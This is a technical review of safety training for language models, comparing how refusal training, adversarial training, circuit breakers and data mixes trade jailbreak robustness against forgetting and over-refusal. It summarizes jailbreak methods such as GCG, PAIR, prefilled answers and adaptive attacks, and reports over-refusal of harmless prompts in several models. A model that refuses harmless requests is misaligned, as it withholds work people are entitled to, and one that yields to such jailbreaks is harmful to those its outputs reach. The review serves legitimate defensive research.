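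Chen and colleagues also found that divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than *RL's Razor* suggests. Across their runs with the two smallest models, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles gave the small Llama model a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while training on its own general knowledge answers gave a divergence of 39.3 and severe forgetting. Comparing divergences across tasks may be misleading because the tasks need answers of different lengths. But even within the general knowledge task, training the two small models on the larger model's answers produced more divergence and less forgetting than training them on their own.

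Safety training is a particularly hard case for the rule because its goal is to change the model's behavior on the new task. If the old model answers a harmful request 80% of the time and the new one 1% of the time, the divergence from old to new is at least

0.8 log(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.99) ≈ 3.2

however well the model keeps its other abilities. Reinforcement learning may also struggle if the model almost never refuses. With a refusal rate of 0.1%, only about 0.4% of groups of four samples contain a refusal to reinforce. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the desired behavior was far from anything the model already did.

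### On-policy training for refusal

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of on-policy data in safety training. Its method, OPSA, is a form of output distillation in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless prompts it encourages a helpful answer. The model in training writes a response without this instruction, and at each token the loss pulls its probabilities toward the teacher's.

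The experiment compared OPSA with *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also gets its safety data from the starting model but trains on a fixed, filtered set of responses. Both methods used the same pool of prompts and trained all the weights. The reasoning scores are averaged over five tests and the over-refusal rates over two.

| Model | Reasoning: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA | ASR: ThinkSafe / OPSA | Over-refusal: ThinkSafe / OPSA |
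|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 | 19.0% / 15.4% | 14.8% / 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 | 13.8% / 3.9% | 4.6% / 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 | 1.1% / 1.9% | 8.1% / 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 | 42.0% / 32.3% | 13.9% / 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 | 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.0% / 4.1% |

OPSA preserved reasoning better in all five models, by an average of 3.0 points. Without HumanEval, a test with only 164 programming problems, the average advantage falls to 1.6 points. Over-refusal was lower with OPSA in four models but more than twice as high in Qwen3-1.7B. Both methods increased over-refusal, which started below 2% in all five models.

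The safety gains also depended on the attack. OPSA was consistently better when attackers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. But PAIR, which repeatedly revises a prompt based on the model's replies, succeeded more often against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in three of the five models.

This experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of on-policy data, because Fu and colleagues also replaced next-token loss with one that compares full probability distributions and chose the teacher's safety instruction by testing 30 candidates. On-policy distillation can also harm general abilities. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens carry 80% of the training signal, and that style changes at other tokens can distort these abilities.

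### SAVeR²

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combined reinforcement learning with several of the remedies from continual learning. Their procedure has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Supervised fine-tuning on 100 harmful prompts teaches the model to assess the request, identify any harm, refuse and offer a safe alternative.
2. **Data selection.** The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times. Its average reward measures how difficult the prompt is, and the selection favors prompts of moderate difficulty.
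3. **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO trains the model on harmful prompts together with mathematics, code and general questions. An optional set of borderline prompts from FalseReject rewards the model for recognizing that a request is harmless and answering it.

The warm-up makes refusals common enough to reinforce. Data selection removes prompts the model already handles well. Training on randomly chosen prompts instead failed to converge.

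For harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. These grades are a language model's judgments, though the paper calls them verifiable rewards. They agreed with human ratings 90% to 94% of the time. The mathematics and code rewards are easier to verify because a program can check the answer or run the code.

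SAVeR² also uses gradient projection, here to protect reasoning. Like A-GEM, it projects only when there is a conflict, in this case between the safety gradient and the reasoning gradient. To avoid losing too much of the safety gradient, it uses only the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. This could leave the most vulnerable abilities unprotected.

The next table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge for three DeepSeek models. STAR-1 is supervised training on fixed safety data, and the GRPO baseline uses a single reward for safe responses.

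| Model | Before | STAR-1 | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² nearly eliminated the average loss, though the 7-billion-parameter model still fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. It also had the highest average safety score at every size. Its lead over GRPO was 14 points at 7 billion parameters, but the average includes two measures of whether the model recognizes danger while reasoning, which SAVeR² specifically rewards. Without those two measures, the lead was under 4 points.

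Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of its reasoning that correctly identified the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Over-refusal is the main weakness. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with false refusals averaged over three tests.

| Training | False refusals | Safe responses |
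|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without borderline prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with borderline prompts | 22.3% | 96.0% |

Adding borderline prompts cut over-refusal by more than half and lowered the safety score by 3 points, but the model still refused almost five times as many harmless prompts as it did before training. The paper's main safety results match those of the version without borderline prompts, so the reasoning scores appear to come from that version, which refused nearly half of the harmless test prompts. The paper gives no separate reasoning scores for the version with borderline prompts.

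SAVeR² also provides evidence against using divergence on the new task as a general measure of forgetting. The trained model diverged strongly from the original on safety prompts but very little on general ones. The mathematics and code examples may have helped keep it close to the original on general prompts.

### On-policy data or replay?

For ordinary tasks, there is good evidence that on-policy data itself reduces forgetting. Reinforcement learning kept its advantage over supervised training when researchers removed the KL penalty or the training signal from wrong answers. Supervised training gained much of the same advantage when the model kept generating fresh answers to train on.

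The GRPO baseline suggests that on-policy data isn't always enough to preserve general ability during safety training. At 7 billion parameters, GRPO lost almost as much general ability as supervised training on STAR-1. At 14 billion it lost much less, but the methods also used different training data and rewards.

The mathematics, code and general questions in SAVeR² act like general-data replay, and the borderline prompts act like safety replay. Comparing models trained with and without the borderline prompts clearly shows that these prompts reduced over-refusal. What preserved the model's reasoning is less clear. Removing the general data lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 93.1 to 90.6 on a mathematics test and from 33.7 to 30.1 on LiveCodeBench. Removing the projection caused similar losses, and all these differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

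The paper is also inconsistent about how it uses the reasoning data. According to the main text, the reasoning gradient is added to each update, which would make the method a form of replay. In the pseudocode, only the projected safety gradient updates the weights, so the reasoning data would be used only to choose the update's direction.

It is therefore not yet clear how much on-policy data and replay each help preserve reasoning. A direct test would train four copies of one model on the same harmful prompts, two with fixed responses and two with freshly sampled ones. One copy in each pair would also train on general and borderline prompts. All four would need the same loss and similar final attack success rates, because a model that has learned less about refusing may also have lost less reasoning.

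## What tradeoffs have been measured in adversarially trained models?

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer looks for changes to a harmful prompt, or to the model's internal representation of it, that would make the model comply. It then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. Used alone, this tends to produce a model that refuses everything, so developers add a second loss on harmless data.

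The second loss, often called the retain loss or utility loss, is either replay or distillation. It usually preserves scores on knowledge tests, but many adversarially trained models still refuse about half of XSTest's safe prompts.

### The retain loss is a form of replay

Most of these methods minimize

loss = adversarial loss + λ × retain loss

They differ mainly in how they attack the model during training and in what the retain loss preserves:

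- Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2 along with HarmBench. Its retain loss is ordinary next-token training on UltraChat, a dataset of harmless conversations, which makes it general-data replay.
- Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use the same kind of replay. Their method, CAT, perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, which is much cheaper than searching for adversarial text.
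- Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, suppress the internal direction associated with refusal while training the model to refuse. They replay 5,000 UltraChat examples and 150 XSTest prompts with helpful answers.
- Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, penalize changes in the model's internal representations of replayed text. This combines replay with regularization.
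- Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, penalize the KL divergence from the original model's outputs on UltraChat. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), therefore uses output distillation.

A model with one weight shows how λ moves the result along a Pareto front. Suppose training changes the weight by δ, the adversarial loss is ½(δ − 2)² and the retain loss is ½δ². The adversarial loss plus λ times the retain loss is lowest at δ = 2/(1 + λ), so a larger λ lowers the retain loss and raises the adversarial loss.

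| λ | δ | Adversarial loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Every row is on the Pareto front for these two losses, because any other δ that lowered one loss without raising the other would also lower the weighted total.

Developers care about attack success and over-refusal, not training losses. If over-refusal comes from over-generalization, a retain loss on ordinary data should protect knowledge scores much better than it protects answers to borderline prompts.

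*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in four chat models. Its method, also called MixAT, trains on reworded harmful prompts with CAT's perturbations added, and replays harmless data. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.1 points, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered fell by 25 to 59 points. Even the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, dropped from 98.8% to 47.2%.

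Dékány and colleagues also tested two retain losses in latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's internal activations. The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B. Worst-case ASR is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the attacks worked.

| Training | XSTest compliance | MMLU | Worst-case ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 56.2 | 100% |
| LAT with next-token loss | 38.4% | 22.9 | 52.5% |
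| LAT with KL penalty | 93.2% | 55.4 | 97.5% |

With the KL penalty, the model kept most of its helpfulness but remained almost as vulnerable as before. With next-token loss, it became safer but lost much more helpfulness. Even with the KL penalty, accuracy on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 50.3%. Dékány and colleagues had trouble tuning latent adversarial training (LAT), so better results may be possible with either loss.

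They also measured the tradeoff between robustness and utility without retraining, by multiplying a trained LoRA adapter's update by a number between 0 and 1.5. Up to 1, this is the same as taking a weighted average of the original and trained weights. Larger multipliers increased robustness but reduced utility, and above 1 over-refusal increased sharply. For MixAT, multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of utility.

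### What the 2024 methods cost

Mazeika and colleagues used R2D2 to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against GCG, an automated attack. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30% to 32% against two Llama 2 chat models. Robustness improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, while a Mistral chat model scored 6.5. The researchers concluded that the training had preserved general performance.

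That conclusion missed a good deal of over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues asked the R2D2 model 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format that users would normally encounter. It refused 308 (5.4%), while Zephyr, the closest comparison without adversarial training, refused none. MMLU tests usually leave out the chat format, and without it the R2D2 model had scored slightly higher than Zephyr (61.7 against 60.3). In later tests by Dékány and colleagues, adding the chat format lowered the R2D2 model's MMLU score from 56.1 to 47.8 and Zephyr's only from 56.2 to 55.6.

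The R2D2 model seems to have learned to refuse requests worded as blunt commands, which made up most of the harmful prompts in its training data. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please". Polite wording could also get it to answer harmful requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimated that CAT needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. On Zephyr, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. But the CAT-trained Zephyr refused 217 of the 5,700 MMLU questions, even though CAT used seven harmless examples for every harmful one. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.28 to 5.51.

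A variant called CAPO uses no harmless data. Its preference loss, which resembles DPO's, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. CAPO led to 2 MMLU refusals in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, compared with 20 for CAT. PAIR never succeeded against the CAPO version but succeeded 40% of the time against the CAT version, the same rate as before training. One other attack worked better against the CAPO version than against the CAT version. A reference model can therefore sometimes replace a replay set, at least in a model this small.

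Yu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that internal perturbations increase robustness without increasing over-refusal. They trained two copies of each model on the same data, one with the perturbation and one without. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B. ASR is the average over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks, and XSTest compliance is measured on 100 prompts held out of training.

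| Training | XSTest compliance | MMLU | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 58.9 | 70.9% |
| Refusals without perturbation | 88.4% | 58.2 | 41.6% |
| R2D2 | 80.0% | 57.2 | 27.2% |
| CAT | 83.6% | 57.6 | 27.0% |
| Refusal-feature training | 88.4% | 58.2 | 18.4% |

The perturbation more than halved attack success while compliance stayed at 88.4%. In the same comparison on Llama 3, it lowered average attack success from 16.5% to 7.8%, and compliance was about one point higher.

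The high compliance may not carry over to other borderline prompts, because the 150 XSTest prompts used for training came from the same ten types as the 100 used for testing. Yu and colleagues also scored compliance using three classifiers built to detect harmful answers, which may be poor at identifying refusals of harmless requests.

### Circuit breakers

To build circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues train a model so that its internal representations of harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. If an attack gets past the model's refusal, the harmful answer should then break down into nonsense. This is not adversarial training in the usual sense, because the trainer does not search for attacks.

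The retain set contains UltraChat conversations and XSTest prompts. For Llama 3, which already refused most harmful requests, Zou and colleagues also added examples of refusals to the set, which is safety replay in the sense used for later task training. Removing these examples made the model somewhat more robust but reduced its capabilities. The weight on the retain loss starts at zero and rises until it equals the weight on the circuit-breaking loss.

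Average attack success over ten tests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the same requests. Most of these are everyday requests, so the rates do not measure how the models handle borderline ones.

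Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a simpler defense, a small classifier trained to detect harmful content from the model's activations and stop the answer. They set the classifier's threshold so that the two defenses had nearly equal refusal rates on WildChat. On Llama 3, average attack success over five of the tests was 32.6% for the original model, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attacks were not designed to fool the classifier, so its 6.8% is probably too low.

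Later tests were much less favorable to circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of an attack that Zou and colleagues had found to succeed 10% to 16% of the time. The attack requires direct access to the model's input vectors, so the result may not apply to someone who can only type prompts. But in text-based tests by Hu and colleagues, at least one attack succeeded on 94% of harmful requests. Schwinn also worked on the competing methods CAT and DAT.

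In those tests, the circuit-breaker model answered 67.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, slightly more than the original Llama 3's 66.0%. Hu and colleagues discounted this result because the model had been trained on XSTest.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods train on too narrow a range of harmful prompts. A model may resist an optimized attack but comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. DAT therefore trains on prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate varied requests that would plausibly lead to a given harmful answer. For each of about 100 HarmBench behaviors, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective. They applied CAT's perturbations to these 1,600 prompts.

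The main experiment tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and graded the responses with StrongREJECT. The table lists the attacks only as tests. Its last column also counts plain requests that the model answered at least once in 1,000 tries.

| Training | XSTest compliance | MMLU | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.8 | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
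| CAT | 46.4% | 63.7 | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT-GCG | 45.6% | 61.2 | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT without perturbations | 53.6% | 64.4 | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 46.4% | 63.9 | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT and DAT each answered 116 of the 250 safe prompts, and MixAT-GCG, a version of MixAT that also trains on GCG prompts, answered 114. Despite this similar compliance, worst-case attack success was 36% for DAT, 88% for CAT and 77% for MixAT-GCG. These rates were measured on 100 requests, so differences this large are very unlikely to come from the choice of requests.

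Nearly all of DAT's advantage, however, comes from the Inpainting attack. The combined rate for several attacks must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates, so without Inpainting it would be 13–17% for CAT, 4–10% for MixAT-GCG and 8–18% for DAT. Inpainting also uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts, so DAT was trained on prompts similar to the attack's, although the harmful requests came from a different benchmark.

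Hu and colleagues varied the weight on the KL penalty and the number of attack steps during training to measure the tradeoff between resistance to Inpainting attacks and XSTest compliance for DAT, CAT and MixAT-GCG. DAT had the best tradeoff throughout. At the settings in the table, DAT resisted 68% of the Inpainting attacks, MixAT-GCG 23% and CAT 12%. As DAT's compliance approached the original model's 66%, its robustness fell to about the level of the earlier methods. Much of DAT's extra robustness therefore depends on refusing more harmless prompts.

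A Pareto front based on one attack can also favor a model that is vulnerable to another. The version of DAT without perturbations dominates the main DAT model on compliance and resistance to Inpainting, scoring 53.6% and 77%. However, Best-of-N succeeded against it 88% of the time. Adding the perturbations removed that weakness but lowered compliance by 7 percentage points.

More varied training prompts improved robustness with little loss of compliance. As the number of prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. Robustness also depended on which prompts were used. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts led to 78% resistance, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

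Hu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the loss on any example lies between −M and M, and the generator's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of ε, then

difference between natural risk and training risk ≤ 2Mε

If ε = 0.1, for example, the difference is at most 10% of the loss's full range. But ε was not measured, and the theorem assumes training on the generator's unfiltered output, whereas the actual training used only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts. The bound therefore does not guarantee any particular level of robustness in the trained model.

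On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, DAT did better than MixAT-GCG on both compliance and robustness. It answered 46.4% of safe prompts, compared with 38.8% for MixAT-GCG, and its worst-case attack success rate was 18%, compared with 75%. CAT answered more safe prompts than either, at 54.4%, but its worst-case attack success rate was 93%. DAT lowered Qwen's scores on two science tests by 3.5 to 4.6 points, while CAT lowered them by about 1 point.

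Some differences between DAT and CAT may come from their settings. Hu and colleagues write that they tuned the settings on CAT and transferred them to DAT, but their appendix lists different learning rates, batch sizes and retain-loss weights for Llama 3. They also give no error bars, and XSTest compliance can vary widely between runs. When Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT using three random seeds, compliance was 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%, although worst-case attack success was 12.5% every time. If Llama 3 varies as much, CAT and DAT could have equal compliance partly by chance.

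None of DAT's retain data was chosen to resemble harmful requests. An obvious next test would be to add borderline prompts to the retain set and measure over-refusal on a benchmark from which none of those prompts were taken.

### Why the fronts cannot be overlaid

The methods can't be reliably compared on one chart because papers report different results even for the same models. The next table compares published results for the original Llama 3 8B and for what appear to be the same released versions of two defenses.

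| Measurement | Yu and colleagues | Dékány and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, ASR on plain requests | 10.4% | 25.0% | 33% |
| Original model, XSTest compliance | 97.2% | 98.0% | 66.0% |
| LAT, XSTest compliance | 98.0% | 63.6% | 44.4% |
| LAT, worst-case ASR | – | 40.0% | 94% |
| MixAT-GCG, XSTest compliance | – | 47.6% | 45.6% |
| MixAT-GCG, worst-case ASR | – | 15.0% | 77% |

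Dékány and colleagues found that MixAT-GCG lowers compliance by 50 points, while Hu and colleagues found a drop of 20 points. The results differ almost entirely because the original model's compliance starts much lower in Hu and colleagues' measurements.

Several differences in testing probably contribute. Yu and colleagues used 100 XSTest prompts, while the other two groups used all 250. Dékány and colleagues tested compressed, 4-bit versions of the models, on only 40 harmful requests. The judges and the number of attempts also differed. Hu and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each plain request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. A model with a 0.1% chance of complying on each try has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 tries.

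In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the base Zephyr model answered 85% of plain harmful requests and the base Llama 3 model answered 25%, so the same final attack success rate is a much larger improvement for Zephyr.

Attack success rates can vary widely when the same test is repeated. Dékány and colleagues ran the PAIR attack three times against one CAT model, and it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. Zou and colleagues measured a PAIR success rate of 59.9% against the released R2D2 model, while Dékány and colleagues measured 7.5%.

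Robustness also depends on whether the attack was designed for the model under test. Dékány and colleagues attacked a CAT version of Zephyr with prompts developed against the original Zephyr, and then with prompts developed against the CAT model itself:

| Attack | Developed against the original model | Developed against the CAT model |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| PAIR | 15.0% | 55.0% |
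| GCG | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Adapting the attack raised its success rate by a factor of about four or five. Adapting the attacks used in training also made Llama 3 more robust. Worst-case attack success was 25% when Dékány and colleagues updated MixAT's adversarial examples as the model changed, and 52.5% when they prepared all the examples in advance.

A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The same is true of results from the replay studies that used only plain or prewritten harmful prompts.

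## What tradeoffs have developers measured in released models?

A developer can train the same model on several data mixes and test every version the same way, which avoids most of the problems of comparing results from different papers. Meta published such sweeps for Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. Developers' reports from 2026 mostly compare a new model with its predecessor, and the two usually differ in much more than their safety data.

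### Meta's data-mix sweeps

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in the mix and varied the amount of safety data. They trained six versions:

| Share of available safety data | Safety examples (approximate) | Share of the whole mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.1% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 5.3% |
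| 100% | 100,000 | 10% |

As Meta increased the amount of safety data, the average score from its safety reward model rose and the least safe responses became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data.

However, the helpfulness score did not reflect a rise in false refusals. The researchers noticed that versions trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect refusals. They ran it on ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline ones, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and found the rise in both sets. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary prompts (one in 2,000), but a much larger share of the borderline ones.

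This is what the over-generalization account predicts. Helpfulness data still made up 90% of the largest mix, and it protected ordinary answers almost completely but did not stop refusals of borderline prompts from rising. The sweep is less informative about how robust the refusals are, because a reward model graded safety and the researchers did not report attack success rates for the six versions. It is also unclear which stage of training they varied, because they call it RLHF but describe supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model.

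Meta's researchers also found that context distillation led to more false refusals when they used it on helpful prompts. In this technique, they put a safety instruction in front of a prompt, collected the model's response, and trained the model to respond that way without the instruction. Even with harmful prompts, this could replace a good response with a vague one. They therefore used only harmful prompts, and kept a new response only if the safety reward model preferred it to the original. Zhang and colleagues later used a similar comparison in *DataRx* to choose examples for safety replay.

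In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta plotted the violation rate (the share of responses that break a safety policy) against the false refusal rate for many mixes of safety and helpfulness data. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to be about equally safe. If extra safety data increases false refusals, as it did for Llama 2, the smaller model has to over-refuse more to reach the same level of safety.

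To reduce false refusals, the Llama 3 training data also included helpful answers to borderline prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. Meta's researchers concluded from their experiments that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity.

In the *FalseReject* survey of released models, Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-4.5 and o1 complied with fewer harmless prompts than the small Llama-3.2-1B. This is compatible with larger models having a better tradeoff between safety and willingness to answer, because a developer can use that advantage to make a model safer instead of more willing to answer. The survey tested each model only at the balance its developer chose.

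Meta mixed helpfulness and safety data in the same stage of training for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Mixing the data limits forgetting, so neither sweep measures how much capability the models would have lost if trained on refusals alone.

### Removing data from open recipes

Developers of open models can also test a full training mix by removing parts of it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) does this with SafeTulu, a version of the open Tülu post-training data with a filter meant to exclude examples that make a model less safe. The next table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B. ActorBreaker is an attack that spreads a harmful request over a conversation, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

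| Training data | ASR, GCG | ASR, ActorBreaker | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 47.7% | 43.0% | 19.8 | 37.2 |
| Random examples removed | 52.0% | 41.7% | 21.3 | 45.2 |
| Filtered by a language model | 47.3% | 39.7% | 21.1 | 45.8 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 36.3% | 22.4 | 46.1 |

SafeTulu lowered GCG's success rate by 11 points compared with the full mix and by 15 compared with random removal. The model lost no measured capability. Its IFEval score rose, but removing random examples raised the score almost as much, so the increase is not evidence that filtering improves instruction following.

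Filtering out the examples that a language model judged unsafe hardly changed the success rate of GCG, a jailbreak attack. Perhaps much of the harmful influence came from examples that look innocent, as in the experiments where ordinary task data weakened refusals. Filtering is an alternative to adding more safety data, but GCG still succeeded more than a third of the time.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tests the opposite change, removing the refusals themselves. It describes a training mix for computer-use agents, models that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The mix combined recordings of ordinary tasks with safety examples in which the agent either refuses outright or continues while handling a risk.

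With the full mix, the agent completed 49.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, and avoided 66.3% of the attacks in OS-BLIND. An agent trained for the same number of steps without the 81 refusal examples avoided only 13.0%. A small number of refusals in an agent's training data can therefore have a large effect, just as a few hundred were enough in most controlled studies of safety replay.

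The 66.3% reflects more than good judgment, because OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided if the agent refuses, continues safely or fails to carry out the task. An agent that was incompetent or refused every request could therefore do well. The OSWorld score rules out both extremes, but OSWorld consists of ordinary tasks and does not measure over-refusal of borderline ones.

### Changing what counts as a good answer

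Changing the amount of replay usually makes a model answer fewer harmful prompts but refuse more borderline ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives every prompt a danger score and refuses if the score is above a cutoff. Scores average 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for borderline prompts, and within each group they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cutoff | ASR | Over-refusal rate |
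|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

Adding refusals to the training data lowers the cutoff, and adding helpful answers raises it. Either change moves the model along the same curve. To improve both rates, the developer has to move the two groups of scores further apart. If the average for harmful prompts rose to 3, a cutoff of 1.5 would give 7% for both rates. Replaying well-matched borderline prompts can increase the separation as well as move the cutoff, so the content of the replay data often matters more than the amount.

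In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, another way to improve separation. It teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI plotted jailbreak resistance against over-refusal and reported that its o1 reasoning models improved on both.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) tests a similar idea in a more controlled way. It describes training Llama-2-7B to reflect on whether a request is safe before responding, and raising the share of such examples from zero to 100% in ten-point steps. As the share rose, refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell steadily, while compliance with its unsafe prompts and accuracy on MMLU barely changed. Within the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families, larger models benefited more, which agrees with Meta's finding for Llama 3. The results are good evidence that a better target response can reduce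 over-refusal without making a model less safe, at least on undisguised requests.

Harmful and legitimate requests are sometimes identical, so a model can't tell them apart however well it reasons. Suppose 100 people send the same question about how a toxin works, and ten of them want to poison someone. Refusing would fail the 90 people with good reasons to ask, while answering in full would help the other ten. If the model refused at random 40% of the time, its attack success rate (ASR) would be 60% and its over-refusal rate would be 40%. The two rates would add up to 100% at any refusal probability.

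A third kind of response can get around this limit. The model could explain in general terms how the toxin affects the body but leave out how to make it and what dose would kill. Most of the 90 would learn what they wanted to know, and the 10 would get little practical help.

OpenAI adopted an approach it calls safe completions for GPT-5 in 2025. Training rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy and no longer depends on classifying the user's intent as good or bad. OpenAI reported that this made the model safer and more helpful, in production and in controlled internal experiments.

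Multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score shows how such a reward could work. These scores for the toxin question are invented:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Full instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Replaying refusals or full answers could not teach a model to give the general explanation, because neither set of examples contains it. A developer can get the same benefit from replay by adding such explanations to the replay data, because the improvement comes from the new response, whichever method is used to teach it.

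Part of the apparent gain from safe completions may depend on how the test counts partial answers. On FalseReject's test prompts, Llama 3.1 405B's compliance rate was 22 points below Llama-3.2-1B's. When Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for safe partial compliance, the gap shrank to 12 points (74.6% versus 86.6%). An over-refusal rate that counts only refusals doesn't measure how unhelpful a partial answer can be, such as a general explanation that omits the details a toxicologist needs.

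### Results in 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. Most of the tests are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The table summarizes what developers reported in 2026 about harmful and benign requests.

| Model | Compared with | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Safer or about equal in every category | Fewer unnecessary refusals |
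| Claude Sonnet 5 (coding agent) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Refuses malicious cyber requests much more reliably | More over-refusal |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 and other recent models | About as safe as Opus 4.8 | Among the lowest over-refusal rates |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Better overall | Unjustified refusals "low" |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | About the same | Unjustified refusals "low" |

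Sonnet 5 is the clearest example of a model trading helpfulness for safety. Anthropic reports that it became safer but less helpful on the same group of cybersecurity tests. In contrast, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards used in deployment, so the results measure the model itself.

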